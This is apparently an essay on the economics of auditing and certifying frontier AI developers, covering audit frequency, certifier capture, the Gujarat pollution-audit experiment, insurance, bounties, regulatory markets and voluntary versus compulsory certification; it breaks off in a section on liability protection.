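The main objection to safety cases is that the developer chooses the argument, and so can dwell on dangers it has under control, leave out others, and pick the tests that support its conclusion. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety cases can decay into "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. They also report a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They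 reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

A certifier can reduce the developer's control by publishing a list of dangers that every safety case must address and choosing its own tests for the most important claims. It could also pay a separate team to write the strongest case against the system. None of this helps with a danger that neither the developer nor the certifier has imagined, but ordinary testing has the same weakness.

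### How often to audit after certification

Once a developer has its certificate, it may save money by cutting safety work. Suppose this gains it G in each period. The certifier audits with probability a, an audit detects the cut with probability d, and the developer then pays a fine F. The developer expects to gain

G − a·d·F,

so cutting safety is unprofitable if

a·d·F ≥ G.

If the gain is $50 million, an audit detects the cut 60% of the time and the fine is $500 million, the certifier must audit at least 50/(0.6 × 500), or one in six, of the periods on average. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same calculation, without the detection rate, for people who might misreport their circumstances to get a benefit or a loan.

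Audits that check only current practice have to be unpredictable. A developer that knows the certifier comes every sixth period can cut back on safety in the other five. Scheduled audits can work if the auditors examine reliable records of the whole interval since their last visit.

The condition also shows how to trade depth against frequency. Suppose a $1 million audit detects a cut 60% of the time, while a $450,000 audit detects it 15% of the time. The cheaper audit is needed in two periods out of three, at an average cost of $300,000 a period, while the deeper one is needed in only one period out of six, at an average of about $167,000. If an audit's detection rate is below 10%, even auditing every period isn't enough.

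### Auditors who can't commit

An auditor may find it hard to keep auditing often enough, because once audits deter violations, there are none to find. Suppose the auditor plans to inspect one period in five, which is more than the one in six needed, so the developer complies. Each audit costs $1 million and finds nothing, so an auditor that decides each period whether to audit will be tempted to skip it. If the developer expects this, it will start cutting safety again.

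Suppose catching a violation is worth $20 million to the auditor. An audit that costs $1 million and catches 60% of violations then pays for itself only if the chance of a violation is at least 1/(0.6 × 20), or one in 12. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the developer cuts safety in one period in 12 and the auditor inspects one period in six. Committing to inspect one period in five would cost the auditor about $33,000 more per period on average and would stop the violations altogether.

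*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar advantage to commitment in a model of data deletion. When people ask a company to delete their data, it is supposed to remove the data's influence from its trained models, which can make the models less accurate. An auditor runs several imperfect tests and fines the company if it fails any of them. The paper proves that the auditor gets better results for the cost by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, because the company adjusts its behaviour to the announced level. In the experiments, both the auditor and the company did better with disclosure.

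The paper also finds that the auditor can sometimes inspect less when there are more deletion requests. The company loses more accuracy when it honours more requests, so it deletes less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to detect. This result depends on how deletion works and may not apply to other safety rules.

A certifier should therefore publish how often it will audit but not the dates or the test questions. It could set aside the money in advance and choose the dates by a public lottery, so it can't quietly skip audits when nothing seems wrong. Das and colleagues find that if the auditor can commit to an audit policy in advance, adjusting audit rates to what people report has no advantage over fixing them beforehand. Their result depends on having so many people that no single report affects the total. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so a certifier might still gain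 by responding to what each one does.

### Which updates should reopen a certificate

Brundage and colleagues want a review whenever something the auditors certified changes materially, such as the model version, its safety settings or how customers access it. Changes at an airline or aircraft maker can similarly require an amended approval. But nobody has agreed what counts as material for AI, and developers update their systems much more often than aircraft makers do. Seemingly small changes, such as connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter, can make misuse much easier. The table shows one possible set of rules.

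| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the certified one | Repeat the safety tests before release |
| New tools, wider permissions or weaker filters | Review every conclusion that depended on the old settings |
| A serious incident | Review the affected safeguards, and suspend the certificate if they failed |
| New instructions, or new rules for choosing which model answers a request | Compare behaviour automatically with the certified version, and review any large difference |
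| Changes to the appearance of the product | Record the change |

Each update should be compared with the certified version, not the previous one. If ten updates each raise the rate of harmful answers by 10%, each may look minor, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6.

Strict rules can also do harm. If every change means weeks of testing, a developer may put off repairing a dangerous fault. The certifier could let developers make urgent safety repairs immediately and review them afterwards.

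### Periodic and continuous audits

With an annual audit that detects a harmful change 60% of the time, a change made at a random moment would go undetected for about 14 months on average. An automated weekly check that detects it only 10% of the time would catch it in less than ten weeks on average, assuming each check has an independent chance of detecting it.

Continuous monitoring can also reduce the size of the fine needed. In the earlier example, auditing one period in six required a $500 million fine. If monitoring gave the same 60% chance of detection in every period, a fine of about $83 million would be enough.

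Automated monitoring works best for things that change quickly and leave a record, such as a model's answers and settings. It is much less useful for judging whether staff feel able to report a problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine management, safety culture and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of live systems continuously.

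People still have to investigate what the monitors report. An hourly check that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 times would produce about nine false alarms a year for each system. The checks will also need frequent revision, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as reported by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

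## Whether the certifier has reason to report a failure

An auditor can inspect a developer thoroughly and often and still certify an unsafe system, because failing it would hurt the auditor's business. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market that works differently.

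Repeat business is one reason for leniency. Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 in profit on each audit and expects to audit a developer 20 times. If the developer would switch to another certifier after failing, honestly reporting a failure on the first audit costs the certifier $3.8 million in later profit.

A developer can also shop around for a lenient certifier before hiring one. Suppose nine certifiers pass unsafe systems 5% of the time and a tenth passes them 60% of the time. If applying costs 10% of the certificate's value, a developer with an unsafe system would skip the nine and apply to the tenth, expecting a profit. The strictness of the other nine makes no difference unless buyers trust the tenth less.

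Shopping for a certifier does harm even if every certifier is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows this for credit ratings. If agencies sincerely disagree and the seller publishes only the best rating, published ratings are too favourable on average. The bias grows with the complexity of the asset because agencies disagree more about complex assets. Certifiers will probably disagree a lot about AI systems.

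A certifier also profits more from leniency when its mistakes take a long time to discover. If it passes an unsafe AI system, it may collect fees for years before the system does any visible harm.

### A certificate that tells buyers nothing

A certifier can profit from a useless certificate without lying to anyone. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that sets a fee and decides how much of what it learns to publish. Suppose the values of products to buyers are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and only the seller knows what its own product is worth. The certifier gives every applicant the same certificate and charges slightly less than $50 million for it.

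If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, it sells for nothing, while a certified product sells for the average value, $50 million. Every seller therefore pays for a certificate, including the one with the worst product. The certifier takes almost all the money, and buyers learn nothing. As Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency*, only the absence of a certificate would be informative, and in this outcome every seller has one.

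If some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier refuses to certify those and reveals only that the rest meet a minimum standard. Such a certificate may be inadequate for safety, because the certifier chooses the standard that earns it the most, which depends on what buyers will pay and not on the harm to anyone else.

Stahl and Strausz trace the result to two assumptions. The first is that all the products would sell without certification, so certification only redistributes money. The second is that the certifier charges the same price for every certificate. In their model, a certifier that can charge different prices for different certificates earns the most by revealing everything. But in practice, such pricing would tempt the certifier to be lenient, as would paying it only when systems pass.

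### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier publishes what it promised to publish. A real certifier might pass a system that failed in exchange for money or the promise of future contracts, which economists call capture. The main argument that certifiers will resist capture is that nobody will pay for a certificate from a certifier known to pass systems that failed.

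Suppose a certifier gains b by passing an unsafe system, and would lose future profits worth L if anyone found out, which happens with probability d. It stays honest if

b ≤ d·L.

A certifier that makes $5 million a year has future profits worth about $50 million at a 10% interest rate. If exposure is certain and immediate, it should refuse any inducement below $50 million to hide a failure. If there is only a 20% chance of exposure, three years later, the expected loss falls to about $7.5 million. In the earlier example, the release was worth $5 billion to the developer, which could easily offer more than $7.5 million.

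The certifier would need profits of $500 million a year to resist an offer of $5 billion, even if exposure were certain and immediate. Strausz (2005) similarly concludes in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge. Honest certification also tends towards monopoly, because a certifier with many clients has more to lose from one dishonest certificate. Competition that drives down fees can therefore make certifiers easier to capture.

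Models of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, add two more conditions. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency may rate honestly until investors trust it, then inflate ratings to profit from that trust. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) found that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take the ratings at face value. A specialist AI certifier could easily fail both conditions, since it might earn all its income from a few developers, and people might rely on its certificates without ever reading the reports.

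Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that real rating agencies respond to these incentives. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got agencies to agree to take payment upfront. This stops a company from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the company can still hire another agency next time.

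### Whether buyers should pay instead

Having buyers pay the certifier might avoid the problem with payment by sellers, but Stahl and Strausz find that an honest certifier's certificates are more informative when sellers pay.

When sellers pay for certification, those with good products buy it to prove their quality and those with bad products don't, so a missing certificate is also informative. When buyers pay, they use certification to check a seller's claims, and nobody learns anything if a buyer decides not to check.

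A certifier that sells to buyers also gains from keeping them unsure. Suppose a good product is worth $10 to a buyer, a bad one is worth $2, and both cost $6. A buyer who thinks good and bad are equally likely would pay up to $2 for a check, which has a 50% chance of preventing a $4 loss. A buyer who is 90% sure the product is good would pay only 40 cents. In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier sets its fee at the level that leaves buyers least informed, because that maximises demand for checks.

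They leave capture out of the comparison, although they consider it a primary concern. They argue that the seller of a bad product has the same reason to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the official fee. They also find that buyer-paid certification can be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost. In AI safety, the people at risk are often neither buyers nor sellers, so buyers and sellers may both be unwilling to pay for a strict test. A certifier can still take money that originally comes from developers, as long as developers don't choose the certifier and can't make its income depend on the result.

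### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement in Gujarat, India, where a 1996 court ruling requires many highly polluting factories to submit an annual audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water.

The system already had rules against misconduct. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

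The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half the factories for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
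4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories that were still under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The table compares the auditors' readings with the rechecks.

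| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors had reported 29% of readings as within the limit when they were above it. The new system cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors.

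For soot and dust, 73% of the old system's audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the rechecks did. When auditors reported false readings, they seem to have picked numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

Factories also polluted less once their auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less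 than 1.5 times the limit.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting, because it depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same factories had histories of violations.

The experiment also can't show how much each part of the new system contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up readings, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

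They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The experiment lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether auditors and recheckers would eventually collude.

### What carries over to AI

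Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy, but Gujarat had far more auditors than frontier AI does. There, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI model in depth, and they may have different specialities. If three are qualified for a particular audit, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all three. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in industries with such companies might need to last longer than a year.

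Rechecks would be harder to use for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later and expect a similar number. But if two teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, there is no reliable measurement to show which is right. A bonus for matching the second team might encourage both teams to give the most conventional answer.

Some parts of an AI audit can be checked. A second team can confirm whether the auditors read the training logs they cited, reran the tests they reported and examined the model on sale. A regulator could also look for results that cluster just inside the limit, as they did in Gujarat.

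Another option is to plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could give auditors a model trained to misbehave, or remove an incident from a set of records they should cross-check. It would need to do this many times, because an auditor who catches only 70% of planted faults has a 17% chance of catching five in a row. Planted faults also test only whether auditors can find and will report the kinds of fault the regulator can create.

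Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only where factories expected severe penalties. Certifiers who report failures will achieve little if developers can release the system anyway.

### Licensing, clearinghouses and pooled funds

The simplest remedy is to license certifiers and ban the worst conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a client or selling it other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees before collapsing in an accounting scandal. Licensing rules could prevent this while letting developers keep auditors who know their systems. But Gujarat had licences and limits on repeat work, and its auditors still reported false readings. Even under such rules, auditors have an incentive not to report failures if the developer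 chooses and pays them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes removing that choice. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat system. Steady funding could also help new auditors enter the market.

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers could decline to take part. An unsafe developer would probably decline unless customers or the law penalised it for having no audit. The clearinghouse would also be an obvious target for political pressure. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A captured clearinghouse could affect every audit at once.

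Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Even a $10 million contribution could pay for several audits at $1 million each, and the fund could start before any legislation passes.

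However, companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to stop. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. No single developer could then punish an assessor for an unfavorable report, but the industry as a whole might still prefer lenient assessors. A compulsory levy would fix this, but it would require a law.

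### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

A central fund makes a certifier's income independent of the result. Compulsory insurance goes further by making the certifier lose money when it is too lenient. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues for such insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess their safety or hire specialists to do it. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underestimated the risk and lose clients if they overestimated it.

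Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like a conflict of interest. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because customers don't want appliances that might hurt them, whereas much of the risk from AI falls on strangers.

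Another attraction is that the government would not need to judge AI systems itself. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

The most common objection is that insurers have too little data on losses to price the risk. The policy analyst Dean Ball told readers of his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this was why no insurer really wanted to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and can charge more when they are unsure. Charging more for uncertainty would also encourage developers to let insurers examine their systems.

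Catastrophes are a more serious problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm, and its premium would reflect almost none of the other 99%.

Weil accepts this and limits his claim to harms that insurers can afford. For larger ones he suggests making every frontier developer share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as US nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose money if a disaster occurs. That would raise more money, but probably not enough to cover a disaster on the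 scale of COVID-19, which Weil puts at $16 trillion for the United States alone. He argues that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but less so for dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents.

An insurer also has to look at what it insures. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professional firms that promise to pay clients if their staff fail to catch an AI's mistakes. Skilled firms expect to pay less often, so the promise can separate them from unskilled ones. It does so only for a certain range of job values. At best, the width of that range is proportional to

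W + (1 + λ)·q·K,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the chance that its audit reveals how skilled the firm is.

If the firm has $10 million, the insurer has $100 million and the mark-up is 20%, the total is $10 million without audits and $70 million with audits that work half the time, so the range is seven times as wide. AI developers differ from these firms in many ways, but the same problem could arise if an insurer charged them all the industry's average premium, because an unsafe developer would then pay no more than a safe one.

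### Paying auditors for the faults they find

A regulator could instead reward auditors for catching unsafe developers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that a simple bounty of this kind can be self-defeating. In its model, an auditor chooses to be either thorough, which costs 1 and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, or lax, which costs nothing and catches nobody. Developers see the auditor's choice before deciding how safe to be.

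The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays auditors by default but takes the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The table shows the auditor's average profit when the reward is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant incentive, thorough auditor | Vigilant incentive, lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
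| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays nothing once companies behave, as the first row shows. The auditor then becomes lax and the violations return, as with the earlier auditor that couldn't commit to regular audits. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while the lax one loses it for missing the unsafe companies.

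The second row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. If companies are safe anyway, a lax auditor earns more than a thorough one, so standards can slip until companies notice. In the third row, neither scheme makes thoroughness worthwhile at this level of reward.

Bounties have some appeal when unsafe behaviour is common, because the government pays only for results, but they also tempt auditors to exaggerate faults. The main objection to the vigilant incentive is that someone has to discover what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself, and that the threat of losing their pay might put auditors off. That threat would be weak if a fault took five years to discover, because the auditor might close before then. Planted faults could help with both schemes, because a thorough auditor would always have something to find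 and the regulator would know at once what the auditor had missed.

### The case for competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose private certifiers as a way to regulate a technology that governments struggle to keep up with. The government would set the required safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete to find cheaper and more effective ones, while the government would check whether they achieve the required outcomes.

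Hadfield and Clark argue that government staff know less about AI systems than the companies building them, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. They say a private regulator can hire specialists, replace a test as soon as developers learn to pass it, and sell a better method to the whole industry. They acknowledge that private regulators could become too close to their clients, so they want the government to hold these regulators accountable.

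Ball's version, which he calls private governance, is voluntary. A developer that earned a certificate from a licensed body would gain protection from certain lawsuits. Ball doubts that courts would handle those lawsuits well, and he thinks companies tend to ignore the threat of liability for disasters that would bankrupt them anyway.

One reader asked Ball what would stop a careless certifier from offering the least oversight possible. Ball replied that the state could withdraw its licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. This gives safe developers a reason to avoid a certifier with reckless clients. But Ball also said that withdrawal would have such serious consequences that the harm would need to be quite bad to justify it. A certifier might therefore be moderately lenient for a long time without losing its licence. Weil's objection, which applies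 to both versions, is that a government that can reliably tell when private regulators are too lenient needs much of the expertise it hoped to do without.

Bova and colleagues offer some support for regulatory markets. In their simulations, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour than private regulators did, but it also held companies back when the risks were low. Private regulators stopped investing in detection when it no longer changed what companies did. However, the main comparison counts only gains and losses to AI companies. When Bova and colleagues include large harms to other people, excessive regulation matters much less.

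Supporters of private verification also disagree about how much competition there should be. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that checks for catastrophic risks should be compulsory and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks.

Certifiers could compete without seeking developers' approval. A clearinghouse could give more audits to the certifiers that found the most planted faults, and fewer to those that missed them. Certifiers would still have a reason to improve their methods, but a reputation for leniency would lose them work.

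## Voluntary certificates and compulsory audits

The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse and Ball's private governance are both voluntary for developers. This would matter less if customers assumed that any developer without a certificate was unsafe. Economists have an argument that customers should assume this, and that almost every developer would then seek a certificate even if no law required one.

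### Why a missing certificate can be bad news

The argument, known as unravelling, applies when sellers can prove their quality cheaply and buyers believe the proof. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says that a box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

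Suppose five AI developers each have a system, and the systems would be worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million to buyers who knew how safe the systems were. Each developer can prove its system's value at no cost. If none does, buyers pay the average, $30 million, for every system. The table shows what happens next.

| Developers offering no proof | Price without proof | Who gains by offering proof |
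|---|---|---|
| All five | $30 million | The $40 million and $50 million developers |
| $10 million, $20 million and $30 million | $20 million | The $30 million developer |
| $10 million and $20 million | $15 million | The $20 million developer |
| $10 million | $10 million | Nobody |

Only the worst developer has no reason to offer proof, and buyers can identify it because it is the only one without any.

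Grossman shows that the argument works even with a single seller, because the pressure comes from buyers who assume the worst. On this view, the government only has to punish false claims.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. It also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If a developer has 50 test results and customers will read five, the developer reports the best five. Sensible customers then assume that the other 45 are no better than the worst of those five. They aren't fooled, but they know less than if a certifier had chosen which results to report.

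### When developers can stay silent

In practice, many sellers don't voluntarily disclose their quality. Restaurants, for example, usually haven't shown customers their hygiene reports until the law required it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, and several are doubtful for AI.

One assumption is that proof costs nothing. If proof costs $12 million in the example, only the two best developers buy it. The $30 million developer would have $18 million left after paying for proof but gets $20 million without it, so it stays silent along with the two worse developers, and buyers can't tell the three apart.

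A pass-fail certificate can bring some of these middling developers back into certification. A developer whose system would score 73 out of 100 might not pay to publish that number, but might pay for a certificate that puts it in the same group as a system scoring 95. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) show in *Coarse Grades* that the public can learn more from coarse grades than from exact scores because more developers take part, and that pass-fail grading is sometimes the most informative.

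Buyers also have to notice that proof is missing and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player chose whether to reveal information to another. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, and many of those on the receiving end were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. In the five-developer example, suppose 60% of buyers treat a silent developer as average and the rest assume the worst. Buyers would then pay $22 million on average for a silent developer's system, so the $20 million developer does better by staying silent. AI customers may get little such feedback, because an unsafe system can go years without visible harm.

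Developers may also be silent because they have nothing to report. Suppose half of developers have never tested their systems, and buyers value an untested system at the average of $30 million. The two developers with the worst test results can then pass as untested. Buyers would pay about $26 million for a system without proof, which is more than either developer would get by disclosing its results. Requiring developers to publish their test results could make this worse by discouraging them from testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. The law therefore has to require testing as well as publication.

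The most serious problem for AI is that buyers may not pay more for a safe system when the harm would fall on strangers. Even the safest developer then gains nothing from proving its safety, so unravelling never starts. Developers might also prefer that customers not think about the danger. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for every brand.

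### The TRUSTe study

Websites in the early 2000s could pay for a privacy seal to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known seal provider, charged up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used a sample of about half a million popular sites to test whether the seals identified trustworthy ones.

Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The table compares TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

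| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he controlled for popularity and type of site. These comparisons help address the possibility that certified sites were more complex and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

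TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said it refused 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. Edelman accepts that the two standards differ, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. He used SiteAdvisor because it measured what visitors cared about. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. Removing that site would lower the 5.4% only to 5.3%.

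Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection into a lax certificate. A fee can't keep bad sites away if nearly every applicant passes. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

A lax test alone would only make a seal uninformative. For the seal to be a bad sign, untrustworthy sites must also have been more likely to apply. Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. If TRUSTe had passed 90% of trustworthy applicants and 80% of untrustworthy ones, untrustworthy sites would need to have been 2.5 times as likely to apply. A plausible reason for them to apply more often is that a well-known shop needs a seal less than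 a site that visitors have reason to doubt. Edelman had no data on applications, so he couldn't observe application rates directly.

TRUSTe's seal kept its customers, although a worthless seal should eventually lose them. Edelman suggests this happened because visitors were slow to learn and reputable early members had given the seal a good name. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures depend on the assumption that each site behaved in earlier years as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

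The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed website privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to privacy regulation. It later accused TRUSTe, which issued such seals, of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. The final order settling the case bans TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies sites (FTC, 2015).

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members seem to have been better than average, but the difference isn't statistically significant and disappears among sites with forms or downloads. Its strictness also left it with a backlog of applications and only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

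### What compulsion changes

When certification is voluntary, an unsafe developer can sell its system without a certificate. If the law requires a certificate, a developer can avoid applying only by giving up the release, so nearly every developer with something to sell will apply. The certifier then has to detect unsafe developers, because it can no longer rely on them not to apply.

Making a certificate compulsory also makes it more valuable, because a system can't operate without it. Suppose a system would earn $5 billion with a certificate and $4.8 billion without one. A voluntary certificate is then worth $200 million. If applying costs $20 million, a test that unsafe systems pass 5% of the time is enough to deter their developers, who would lose $10 million on average by applying. If the certificate is compulsory, it is worth the full $5 billion. The same developers would then gain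 $230 million on average by applying, and the certifier would have to cut the false-pass rate below 0.4% to deter them.

The next table uses the earlier pool of 40 safe and 60 unsafe developers, with a test that passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. It assumes that developers know whether they are safe, that the voluntary certificate costs 30% of its value, and that developers without one keep selling.

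| | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong certificates | 0 of 36 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Unsafe systems on sale | 60 | 12 |
| Safe systems on sale | 40 | 36 |

The compulsory certificate is less reliable, but far fewer unsafe systems reach the market. A regulator that judged the schemes by the accuracy of their certificates would prefer the voluntary scheme, even though it leaves all 60 unsafe systems on sale. Customers should trust a certificate less once the law requires it, unless the certifier also makes the test stricter.

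### Liability protection as a prize

Governments can attract developers to a voluntary scheme by protecting certified developers from lawsuits. This protection is usually worth most to unsafe developers, who are more likely to be sued.

Suppose a certificate costs $10 million to apply for and brings in $100 million of extra sales. An unsafe developer has a 30% chance of facing a $3 billion court judgment, and a safe one has a 1% chance. The table shows how the certificate's value changes if it also protects the developer from paying the judgment.

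| Protection | Value to a safe developer | Value to an unsafe developer | Highest false-pass rate that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | 10% |
| First $100 million of the judgment | $101 million | $130 million | 7.7% |
| The whole judgment | $130 million | $1 billion | 1% |

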